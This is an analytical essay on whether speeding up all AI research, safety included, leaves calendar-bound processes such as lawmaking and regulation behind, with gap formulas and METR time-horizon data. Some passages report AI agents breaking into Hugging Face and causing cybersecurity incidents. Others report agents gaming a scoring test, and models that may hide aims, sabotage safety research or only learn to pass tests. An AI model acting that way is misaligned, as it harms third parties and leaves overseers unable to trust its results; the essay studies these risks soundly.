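# Which processes run on calendar time when AI progress uniformly speeds up

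## What does it mean for all AI progress to speed up at once?

A uniform speedup of AI progress is a hypothetical in which all AI research, including safety research, arrives earlier or runs faster by the same amount. Researchers who worry about the risks of AI use it to ask whether advancing the whole field does any harm if safety work advances equally. The answer depends largely on whether things outside the field, such as laws, regulators, treaties, public opinion, chip factories and workplaces, also change sooner or faster.

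Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost. Safety research aims to keep them from causing harm, for instance by finding ways to make them act as their developers intend or testing them for dangerous skills before release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies can afford to build them.

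Much of the work is both safety and capabilities research. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better product. A test that exposes a weakness shows engineers what to fix. Safety researchers may therefore unintentionally speed up the arrival of more powerful systems, and some people think this is a reason not to do certain kinds of safety work.

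One defence of such work is that it speeds up safety research along with capabilities. If a safety project brings the entire field forward by three months, a dangerous capability arrives three months sooner, but so does every safety result that researchers would have had by then. When the capability appears, they know exactly as much about controlling it as they would have on the later date.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if drugs or genetic selection made people more intelligent. Smarter people would build superintelligent machines sooner, leaving less time to solve what he called the control problem, which is how to keep such a machine from acting against its makers' interests. But he pointed out that if there is less time only because people think faster, they still do the same amount of thinking in that shorter time.

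The defence holds for research, provided that safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. But research is only part of how a society prepares for a new technology.

### When everything accelerates and when only technology does

Bostrom also imagined a "universal accelerator", an intervention that speeds up literally everything. Its effect would be nil. If brains, clocks, parliaments and laboratories all ran at twice their present speed, the same events would follow in the same order with the same results, and the only thing to have changed would be the unit in which we measure time. (Whether such a change would even be a real one is an old philosophical puzzle.)

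*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from the same idea. It covers a period in which AI systems take over much of research and technology advances very quickly as a result. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if every historical process accelerated equally, history would follow the same course, only faster. But people still think, talk and learn at human speed, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. Speeding up technology therefore amounts to slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it.

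Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to pass a law, and AI systems reach a new level of ability every 12 months. AI advances two levels while the bill is in progress. If new levels start to come every 6 months, it advances four. The legislators work as fast as before, but relative to AI progress they have slowed to half speed. This is equivalent to taking 48 months to pass the bill if AI had not sped up.

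### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925, so that everything happens ten times as fast. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War takes about seven months from its outbreak to the atom bomb. Thirty former colonies become independent states and write constitutions within a year, and the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded in under eight months.

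In this compressed history, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. On average, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which in reality lasted 13 days, begins in late 1928 and ends in 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to dissuade a submarine captain, who wrongly believes that war has broken out, from launching a nuclear torpedo.

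MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think people would have made the same choices at that speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

One problem with the illustration is that it speeds up political events along with technology and leaves only human deliberation at its old rate. Faster technological progress need not shorten a diplomatic crisis. Ships can still take days to cross the Atlantic, and two governments can still take 13 days over a standoff if neither forces the issue. But the crisis would certainly come sooner after the weapon's invention, leaving governments fewer years to develop doctrine, experience and habits of caution. The 31-hour crisis is best read as an illustration of time pressure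 in general.

The second version of the thought experiment avoids this problem. Technology advances on the same calendar as it did from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. Over the century, people get about ten years' worth of waking hours. The danger is easy to see, because officials have less time to understand each new development before the next one arrives and are more likely to make a serious blunder.

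Discussing the paper on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, MacAskill said that a speedup in one thing is the same as a slowdown in another. He said private firms might hand work over to AI systems quickly, but governments would be slower because of data privacy concerns, procurement rules, and doubts about whether it is legitimate to give machines political power. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Congress could sit around the clock with members working in shifts. MacAskill thought this was possible in principle but did not expect anything of the kind to come close to what the situation would need, and the two agreed that the decision to do it would probably come too late.

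Parts of science would also lag. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest gains in fields like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and much slower gains in fields like drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. MacAskill gives the example of an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect life expectancy, which would take 70 years however intelligent the people or machines that designed it.

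MacAskill and Moorhouse mean the tenfold acceleration as a forecast as well as an illustration. They estimated in March 2025 that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year. If that trend lasts until AI contributes as much as people do, total effort will rise sharply, and they think a century of technological progress in under a decade is then likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023) describes a far larger acceleration, in which 5,000 years of economic history pass in a couple of months and the main danger is the collapse of states.

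A safety project that brings the field forward by three months is a much smaller speedup than any of these. The compressed century shows how a speedup can do damage, but not that a small one does much. MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't claim that their accelerated decade would be worse than slow progress, only that it would pose problems people should prepare for now. In the interview, MacAskill went further and said that he expects the pace to be too fast and would recommend slowing it.

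### Bostrom's lever

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* is older and less vivid, but more careful about what doesn't speed up. Bostrom dismissed the universal accelerator as empty and defined a "macro-structural development accelerator", a lever that speeds up the large-scale features of the human condition while everyday human affairs go on at their usual rate. The large-scale features include technology and globally significant changes in politics and culture, while everyday affairs include births, deaths and the events of a person's own life.

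He explained it by describing the reverse. Innovation slows, political upheavals become rarer, and more generations pass within each era. Humans have lived like that for most of their existence. Fifty thousand years ago, a whole millennium might have passed without one significant invention, though a person's day may have been as eventful as it is now, or more so.

Bostrom argued that whether anyone should want to pull the lever forwards depends mainly on how well prepared humanity will be when it reaches certain dangerous transitions, which he called step risks. How speed affects that preparation depends on what it consists of. He compared two cases.

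Bostrom considered two cases. In the first, people can foresee a new weapon that will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future. They need to learn to live without war, as the countries of the European Union did after fighting one another for centuries. That learning takes years of experience, so greater intelligence might do little except bring the weapon sooner. The second case is the control problem, where Bostrom thought that foresight and theory matter most and that experience helps little, since nobody can rehearse the arrival of superintelligence. The number of years beforehand may then matter little in itself, compared with how much thinking people have done and how able they are when superintelligence arrives.

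Bostrom's contrast is still useful, but he put the control problem too firmly on the side of pure thought. He was writing before there were large language models to study. Much safety research now consists of experiments on such models, and cleverness cannot always make an experiment faster.

A uniform speedup of AI also looks worse than Bostrom's lever in one respect. His lever speeds up political structures and culture along with technology, and leaves only the pace of individual lives unchanged. A speedup of AI research doesn't guarantee that any parliament, ministry or treaty conference will act sooner. Some will act somewhat sooner because they react to what AI does, but that has to be shown case by case.

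Bostrom also coined the term differential technological development, in a 2002 paper. Nielsen (2024) describes it as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. A uniform speedup of AI progress favours neither dangerous nor safety-improving work within AI, but it does favour AI over every safeguard that comes from outside AI research.

### An earlier start or a faster pace

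"Speeding up" can mean two things, and people often conflate them. In a one-off shift, every AI milestone arrives the same number of months earlier, so the time between milestones doesn't change. In a faster pace, the time between milestones shrinks by a constant factor, which is ten in the compressed century.

Take three AI milestones, A, B and C, originally due a year apart. The numbers are invented.

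| | Milestone A | Milestone B | Milestone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | month 12 | month 24 | month 36 |
| One-off shift of three months | month 9 | month 21 | month 33 |
| Faster pace, each gap cut from 12 months to 9 | month 9 | month 18 | month 27 |

A arrives in the same month under both speedups. Suppose a regulator then starts writing safety rules for the next generation of systems, which arrives at B, and needs ten months to finish. On the original schedule, the rules are ready in month 22, two months before B. After a one-off shift, they are ready in month 19, still two months before B. Under the faster pace, they are also ready in month 19, a month after B.

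Suppose a law takes effect in month 30 whatever happens in AI. On the original timeline, it is in force six months before C. The one-off shift cuts that margin to three months. Under the faster pace, C arrives three months before the law does, and the problem grows with each later milestone, which is ahead of its original date by three months more than the one before it.

The defence of safety work that spills over into capabilities is a good deal stronger when the spillover moves AI progress forward once than when it speeds up the pace. A single discovery that a rival laboratory would have made three months later anyway is close to a one-off shift, while a tool that makes every AI researcher a third more productive from then on raises the pace. Most spillover from an individual safety project is probably a one-off shift, though a method that becomes a standard part of how companies build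 models could well raise the pace.

The example also shows that two facts about a process matter more than its speed alone. The first is whether it is calendar-bound, like the law with its fixed date, and so finishes at the same time regardless of AI progress. The second is how long a milestone-triggered process, like the regulator's rules, takes once AI reaches the point that starts it. Real processes rarely fit these types neatly, and many follow AI progress only in part.

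The effect of a uniform speedup depends on several kinds of process. One is safety research, which may not speed up as much as the scenario assumes. Outside the laboratories, legislatures pass laws, and regulators then hire staff and learn from accidents, which is slower. States negotiate treaties, and the public learns what AI can do and forms a view about it. Companies and governments build defences against attacks that AI makes easier, including physical defences that have to be manufactured. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and they limit both AI and the response to it. Firms, workers and schools have to change how they operate. AI tools might shorten some of this work, and a speedup would bring those tools sooner too.

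## How can you tell whether a process runs on calendar time, and what does that cost?

You can tell whether a process runs on calendar time by asking when it would have finished if AI had reached every milestone six months earlier. If the finishing date would be the same, the process is calendar-bound. If it would also be six months earlier, a one-off shift doesn't make the process fall behind AI progress. Many processes are in between, and placing them requires knowing what starts them and what determines their length.

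### Four kinds of process

A process runs on calendar time if news about AI cannot change when it starts or finishes. Americans elect a Congress every second November, whatever AI companies have released that year. A factory already under construction is similar, because the owner has placed the order and the builders have begun. A proposed factory does not run on calendar time, because an impressive AI product might persuade the owner to build sooner.

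Other processes start when AI reaches some level or causes some event, and then take a fixed time. Similarly, someone who resigns from a job in March instead of June leaves three months earlier but still works the same notice period. A process is milestone-triggered if an earlier trigger moves its start and finish earlier by the same amount.

The test of whether a process runs on calendar time is whether more effort would shorten it. A tax office's backlog of returns depends on effort, since twice as many clerks would clear it in about half the time. Effort can also respond to events. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and growth picked up after July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

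How long a process takes may also depend on serial time, which more people or computers cannot shorten because each step needs the result of the last. To find the right dose of a blood-pressure drug, a doctor prescribes one, waits a few weeks, measures the effect and adjusts the dose. A second doctor would not speed this up. The test is whether a team of twenty would finish noticeably earlier than a competent team of two.

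Most real processes mix these, so the tests work better on single steps than on a whole process. For example, an accident may prompt a regulator to write rules, a shortage of lawyers may slow the drafting, and the consultation is serial because officials cannot answer comments before they receive them.

### The gap formula

Researchers often measure AI progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Let v be the number of times this horizon doubles in a year, and let τ be the time in years from a trigger to the completed response. The horizon then doubles vτ times before the response is ready. If it doubles twice a year and a rule takes eighteen months to complete, officials who start the rule when AI can do one-hour tasks finish it three doublings later, when AI can do eight-hour tasks.

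τ should be measured from when AI reaches the new level, even if nobody notices at first. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about AI-controlled robots and other machines, splits the delay into three parts: the time until effects become reliably visible, the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, and the time until support reaches the workers or regions affected. Under Liu's definition, a new enforceable obligation ends the delay, but a public statement or preliminary consultation does not. τ should include all three parts. The first can be long even for things that specialists watch closely. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, warns in its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

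A one-off shift of D months doesn't change the gap, because the trigger and the finished response both come D months earlier. If AI progress becomes k times faster, the gap widens to kvτ, because AI advances further in the same number of months.

For a calendar-bound process, like the law with a fixed date, the harm comes from the one-off shift, and people lose all D months of preparation.

Responsiveness, r, is the share of a shift that a process follows. It is 0 for a calendar-bound process, while a milestone-triggered process has r = 1, at least under a one-off shift. Other processes fall in between. If a milestone arrives D months earlier, the process finishes rD months earlier, and people lose (1 − r)D months of preparation. For example, if the milestone arrives three months earlier and r = 0.4, the process finishes 1.2 months earlier and people lose 1.8 months of preparation.

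The same process can have a different r under a faster pace. When the gaps between milestones shrank from 12 months to 9 in the earlier example, the regulator's rules, triggered in month 12, came three months sooner, but milestone B, originally due in month 24, came six months sooner. Responsiveness is then 3/6, or a half, and the regulator loses three months. In general, if AI triggers a process in month S and people need it ready by a milestone originally due in month T, its responsiveness to a faster pace is S/T. Responsiveness is therefore lowest for processes that begin early in the sequence and take years.

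Extra staff can offset faster AI progress when a process's length depends on effort. If the work divides perfectly among people, an agency facing progress k times as fast can keep its gap constant by employing k times as many people. Extra staff can't shorten serial steps, so those steps leave a minimum gap.

### How fast time horizons double

METR estimates time horizons by giving models a set of mostly software tasks and comparing the results with the time skilled people need for the same tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the doubling time was about 7 months over 2019 to 2025 on its original task set, and 89 days for the period since 2024 on a larger set that included longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using the length of task that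 models complete 80% of the time. In November 2026 MIT Technology Review gave a doubling time of four months for METR's chart, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026).

Now take a response that needs 36 months from trigger to completion, and suppose that AI could do one-hour tasks when it began.

| Reading | Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Tasks AI can do at the end |
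|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | about 5 | about a working week |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | between 8 and 9 | over two working months |
| MIT Technology Review, in Newsroom America | 4 months | 9 | about three working months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | about 12 | over two working years |

When the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4, k is 1.75 and the gap grows by four doublings, even though the officials work as fast as before. The last row extends a short recent trend a long way, so it isn't enough to forecast what AI will do in three years. The table is better evidence of how much the gap depends on v.

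Individual measurements of time horizon are poor. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That range covers almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at the faster rates. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit was. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

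The formula depends on the rate of doubling, not on any model's exact horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as precisely known. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size turns nine doublings into eight to ten, which hardly matters for a regulator. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for without METR's data.

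Doublings are also not equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so estimates that begin in those years may overstate the speed of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, a gap of nine doublings is larger than a gap of five over the same stretch, but nobody can say how much larger in any sense that matters to a legislator.

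The bigger question is whether the tasks resemble the work that people care about. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that it may not be general. According to Newsroom America, METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and still found exponential progress on checkable ones. But when models had to design new tests of AI ability, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful.

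*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an upward adjustment for flawed tasks and tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The essay also argues that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

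The gap in level seems real, but whether growth looks slow depends on the success rate used. OpenAI estimates that from March to October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, success was about ten percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long, and over the seven months it rose by more than twenty points at both lengths. If that slope holds for shorter and longer tasks, the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate doubled about twice in seven months, which is close to METR's faster estimates. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and success rates near 80% may well behave differently.

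So v depends on what the response is for. A response to automated hacking should probably use the fast readings, since a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. For rules about employment, where the work is messier, the slow readings are safer, and the gap may be much smaller than nine doublings.

There is also a direct estimate of k for one company, Anthropic. METR researchers spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. If the doubling time was four months in the slower period and the acceleration carries over to time horizons, a 36-month response would span about 18 doublings, with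 a range of 12 to 27.

There are reasons to discount this. METR noted that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Still, a k above 1 is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's pace picked up around October 2025, but METR didn't publish its estimate until November 2026, so anyone who waited for an independent measurement had already used up about a year of τ.

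### Elections, forecasts and advance preparation

An AI accident may prompt a law that then has to wait for an election. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's report on Anthropic came out amid coverage of the US midterms, while rules on independent audits were slowly taking shape in state laws, White House agreements and Congress. An earlier accident may bring such a law forward a great deal or not at all, depending on when it falls in the election cycle.

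Suppose a bill needs 12 months of legislative work, and the legislature does none between months 18 and 24 because of an election and the time it takes to form a new government. The numbers are invented. In each case, the trigger moves three months earlier.

| Original trigger | Earlier trigger | Law originally ready | Law now ready | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| month 8 | month 5 | month 26 | month 17 | 3 |
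| month 12 | month 9 | month 30 | month 27 | 1 |
| month 23 | month 20 | month 36 | month 36 | 0 |

In the top row, starting three months earlier gets the bill through before the election, so the law arrives nine months earlier. In the bottom row, both triggers fall in the pause, so the law arrives no earlier. If elections recur at regular intervals and the trigger is equally likely to fall at any point in the cycle, the average responsiveness is exactly 1, because a trigger one full cycle earlier always produces a law one full cycle earlier. A fixed electoral calendar therefore makes the loss from a one-off shift unpredictable, but doesn't by itself cause a loss on average. Under a faster pace of AI progress, the pause does cause a loss, because it lengthens τ and AI advances further while the legislature is away.

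Anticipation is harder to model. Engineers developed post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, before anyone had a machine that could break older encryption. Despite this early start, US security agencies and a group of companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid transition to it in December 2026, in joint statements on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, according to *AI #197*.

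Whether an early start lets a project finish on time depends on the forecast behind it. Suppose people begin a 24-month project in month 12 because they expect a milestone in month 36, but the milestone will come in month 30. If they learn this by month 6, they can start then and finish on time. If they learn it in month 18, the project is already running and will finish six months late unless extra staff can shorten it. The project's responsiveness is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, only because the news came later.

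Forecasters have been slow to see accelerations coming. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher found that the software engineering predictions they had made for 2026 in mid-January were much too conservative by the following month. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. A process that people start because of a forecast is therefore close to calendar-bound with respect to any speedup the forecast missed.

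Preparing part of a response in advance can remove that part from τ. Liu proposes thresholds that trigger a response agreed beforehand. In Liu's warehouse example, a review begins if the operating hours of autonomous machines rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu stresses that nobody has validated these numbers, and that companies may game whatever indicator a government chooses. Even so, if a legislature can complete 24 months of a 36-month response in advance, only 12 months remain after the trigger. With a doubling every four months, the gap falls from nine doublings to three.

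Advance work is also vulnerable to a speedup, because it has to be finished before the trigger comes. A one-off shift that brings the trigger forward three months does no harm if the legislature would have been ready eight months early, but it delays the response by two months if the legislature would have been ready only one month early. Advance preparation works best for people who start well before they need to, which is hardest when progress keeps beating the forecasts.

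### Estimating responsiveness from past data

The ratio r is the number of months by which a process came forward divided by the number of months by which AI did. Nobody can observe it directly for a single law, because that would require knowing when the law would have passed had AI moved at a different speed. Comparing countries doesn't help much, since AI milestones reach most of them at about the same time. Such a comparison can show that one parliament is faster than another, but that is a difference in τ.

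Averaging out the accidents of politics would take a great many cases. Suppose AI came three months earlier than expected in each case, and laws scatter by about twelve months around their expected dates for reasons unrelated to AI. With n independent cases, the standard error of r is about 12/(3√n), or 4/√n. Getting it down to 0.25, which is barely enough to distinguish an r of a half from a quarter, takes 256 laws. There are not 256 comparable AI laws, and the ones that exist are copied from one another, so they aren't independent.

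Completed laws are also a biased sample, because bills that died have no finishing date. Leaving them out makes legislatures look quicker and more responsive than they are.

The trigger is just as hard to date. Politicians react to what they can see, such as a product, an accident or a newspaper story, and companies decide when to release what they have built. ChatGPT drew far more political attention in 2022 than the research behind it had. If research arrives three months earlier but companies hold their systems back for longer, the public trigger comes less than three months earlier. A parliament that reacts promptly to that trigger will still look slow if its response is timed from the research.

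It is more practical to break a process into steps and ask what each one was waiting for. A step moves with AI if it was waiting for an AI event, but not if it was waiting for a date. When a case could have gone either way, a probability can be used, so a law with an even chance of missing the last session before an election gets an intermediate value. An r of 0.5 may then mean that a process always follows half of the shift, or that it follows all of it half the time and none of it otherwise. The average loss is the same, but in the second case people lose either nothing or the whole D, which matters if the danger comes from missing a deadline altogether.

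## Does safety research really move earlier along with everything else?

Much safety research does move earlier, because it consists of experiments on existing models. Theory, long trials and the training of new researchers move earlier by less, and AI tools may speed up capabilities research before they speed up safety research as much.

A safety project that spills over into capabilities may contribute the same amount of work to both, but that work won't necessarily save each the same amount of time.

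### Work that more people can't shorten

A hundred people can search in parallel for ways to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, but working out what it means for a machine to have a goal may take serial time, which adding people can't shorten. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay on which research to give to AI systems, classes much experimental work as parallel and most theoretical work on the nature of intelligence as serial. The parallel work includes AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if it is working against its owners.

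Suppose making advanced AI safe requires 600 person-years of experiments, which 200 people can finish in three years, and a sequence of theoretical steps that takes ten years however many people work on it. Both start now, and dangerous systems will arrive in eleven years, so the theory will be ready a year early. Then one project completes 400 person-years of the experiments but, as a side effect, brings the dangerous systems forward by eighteen months. The project looks excellent when measured in person-years, but the dangerous systems will now arrive six months before the theory is ready.

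Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, believe this is roughly our situation. They point out that sciences often settle on subtly wrong concepts that only a later generation replaces, and that talented newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research programmes instead of finishing someone else's. A rush of recruits in the last years before advanced AI would quickly add person-years but not elapsed time.

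The argument that safety research would not keep pace assumes that some essential part of that research is serial, which nobody has shown. The best historical examples for this come from mathematics and physics, while engineering has often advanced quickly when governments put more people on it, as in wartime. The argument also assumes that capabilities research is less serial, which is not obvious either. Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel work could slow, or even prevent, the explosive growth that some people expect from automated research. But those limits affect how large a speedup is possible. If capabilities research has sped up, its serial steps did not prevent that, and safety research may still have serial steps that take as long as before.

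*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds the same worry into a model of a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, safety knowledge accumulates at a rate that depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. If the company doubles its computing power and keeps the shares the same, capabilities research runs about 40% faster, but the company learns no more about safety each month. Slowing capabilities research therefore lets people learn more about safety before each new level of AI arrives.

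The model assumes this, so it can't show whether safety research is really like that. Even under this assumption, delay isn't the only remedy. With a fixed limit on what customers lose, moving computing power from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

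### Work that needs a model to study

The main argument that safety research also moves earlier is that much of it can't start until there is a system to study. Nobody could have tested Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, for deception before it existed, and some failures may be too rare in weaker models for anyone to notice. This work is milestone-triggered, so if the model arrives three months earlier, testing starts three months earlier too. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and argues that safety work done close in time to the danger is worth far more than earlier work.

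This is a good reply for a one-off shift. But if the pace increases, a week of testing still fits easily between one model and the next, while a ten-month trial of a model in real use can finish too late, like the regulator's ten-month rules in the earlier example.

Some important knowledge seems to need such trials. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It then added tests for the behaviours it had found, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic can run the new tests quickly on every later model, but it learned what to test for only after the incidents.

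Developers may also hide problems without solving them. If a company trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the model may be safer, or it may only be better at passing those tests. In that case, earlier access to the model doesn't bring understanding forward by the same amount.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

AI agents can already do some safety research, and their speed is evidence about whether the field can keep up. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study, covers ten ways models misbehave, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

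For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring on three to five public tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions didn't count.

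The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvement also showed up on a test the agents had never seen and models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

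The contest wasn't fair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring inflates its result. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time. The study is better evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply than that they have better ideas. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

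In a test closer to what a company would need, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model than Opus 4.8, try to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Those scores come from the auditing tool that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, and cover only the ten failures. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

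Still, 60 hours is very short compared with the months between new models. Automated researchers are also built from frontier models, so a one-off shift makes them arrive earlier too. So the premise that safety keeps up looks sound for failures with good tests.

But the speed depended on short experiments. Five agents made 150 attempts, or about 30 rounds each. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and may take many long runs to observe reliably. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take three months. Adding agents would help only if they didn't need the results of earlier rounds. With time horizons doubling every four months, AI systems could do tasks almost 70% longer by the end of those three months. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

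### Which kind of research AI speeds up first

If AI tools cause the speedup, it is uniform only if they help both kinds of research at about the same time.

Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, and two years pass before it does the same for safety research. In those two years, capabilities researchers do work that would once have taken twenty years, while safety researchers do only two years' worth. If safety research speeds up first instead, perhaps because capabilities researchers are waiting for enough chips to run their largest experiments, safety researchers do the twenty years' work and may solve the main problems before dangerous systems arrive. In both cases all research eventually runs ten times faster, so both would look like uniform speedups to someone who compared only the beginning and the end.

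The usual reason to expect capabilities research to come first is that its results are easier to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that automation could accelerate both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate for this reason. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, adds that the feedback also has to be safe. A developer who wants an AI that makes money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then let it run a company. Each step is riskier but tests more directly whether the AI can make money. Developers can't test whether a superintelligent system is aligned by releasing it, watching for a catastrophe and correcting the mistake afterwards.

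Companies also earn more from capabilities than from safety, and a model with hidden aims would have more reason to sabotage safety research than to sabotage research that makes its successors stronger.

Capabilities research, however, depends more on computing power than safety research does. If chips are scarce, extra AI researchers can do little to speed up experiments on large training runs, while theory needs almost no computing. Measuring capability also gets slower as models improve and the test tasks lengthen from minutes to a week. Many safety experiments can still use short tasks.

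Some safety research will most likely move earlier than the rest. Agents are already speeding up work on failures that people can measure, perhaps as much as they are speeding up capabilities research. Work that depends on judgement will probably come later, and companies may need it before they can rely on the research on measurable failures.

### Judging the results

Someone has to decide what a set of experiments shows about a new model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), also from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such decisions are common in alignment and hard to check, because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. It describes an early stage of automation in which agents run experiments while humans choose the targets and assess the evidence as a whole.

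Combining evidence from several safety tests is hard because their errors may be correlated. Suppose a company runs five tests, each of which misses a dangerous model one time in ten. If the misses are independent, all five tests miss the same model once in 100,000 cases. If the tests share a blind spot, that could happen in one case out of ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect more of these correlations in automated research, because agents share training data and methods, and because a larger body of evidence has more places where correlations can go unnoticed.

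They are mainly concerned about error, but error and delay are linked here. If agents produce ten times as many results, people have to read more, trust the agents' summaries or ignore some of the evidence. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents produced, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. They detected the cheating with another AI model, but warn that a researcher more intent on cheating could manipulate the tests.

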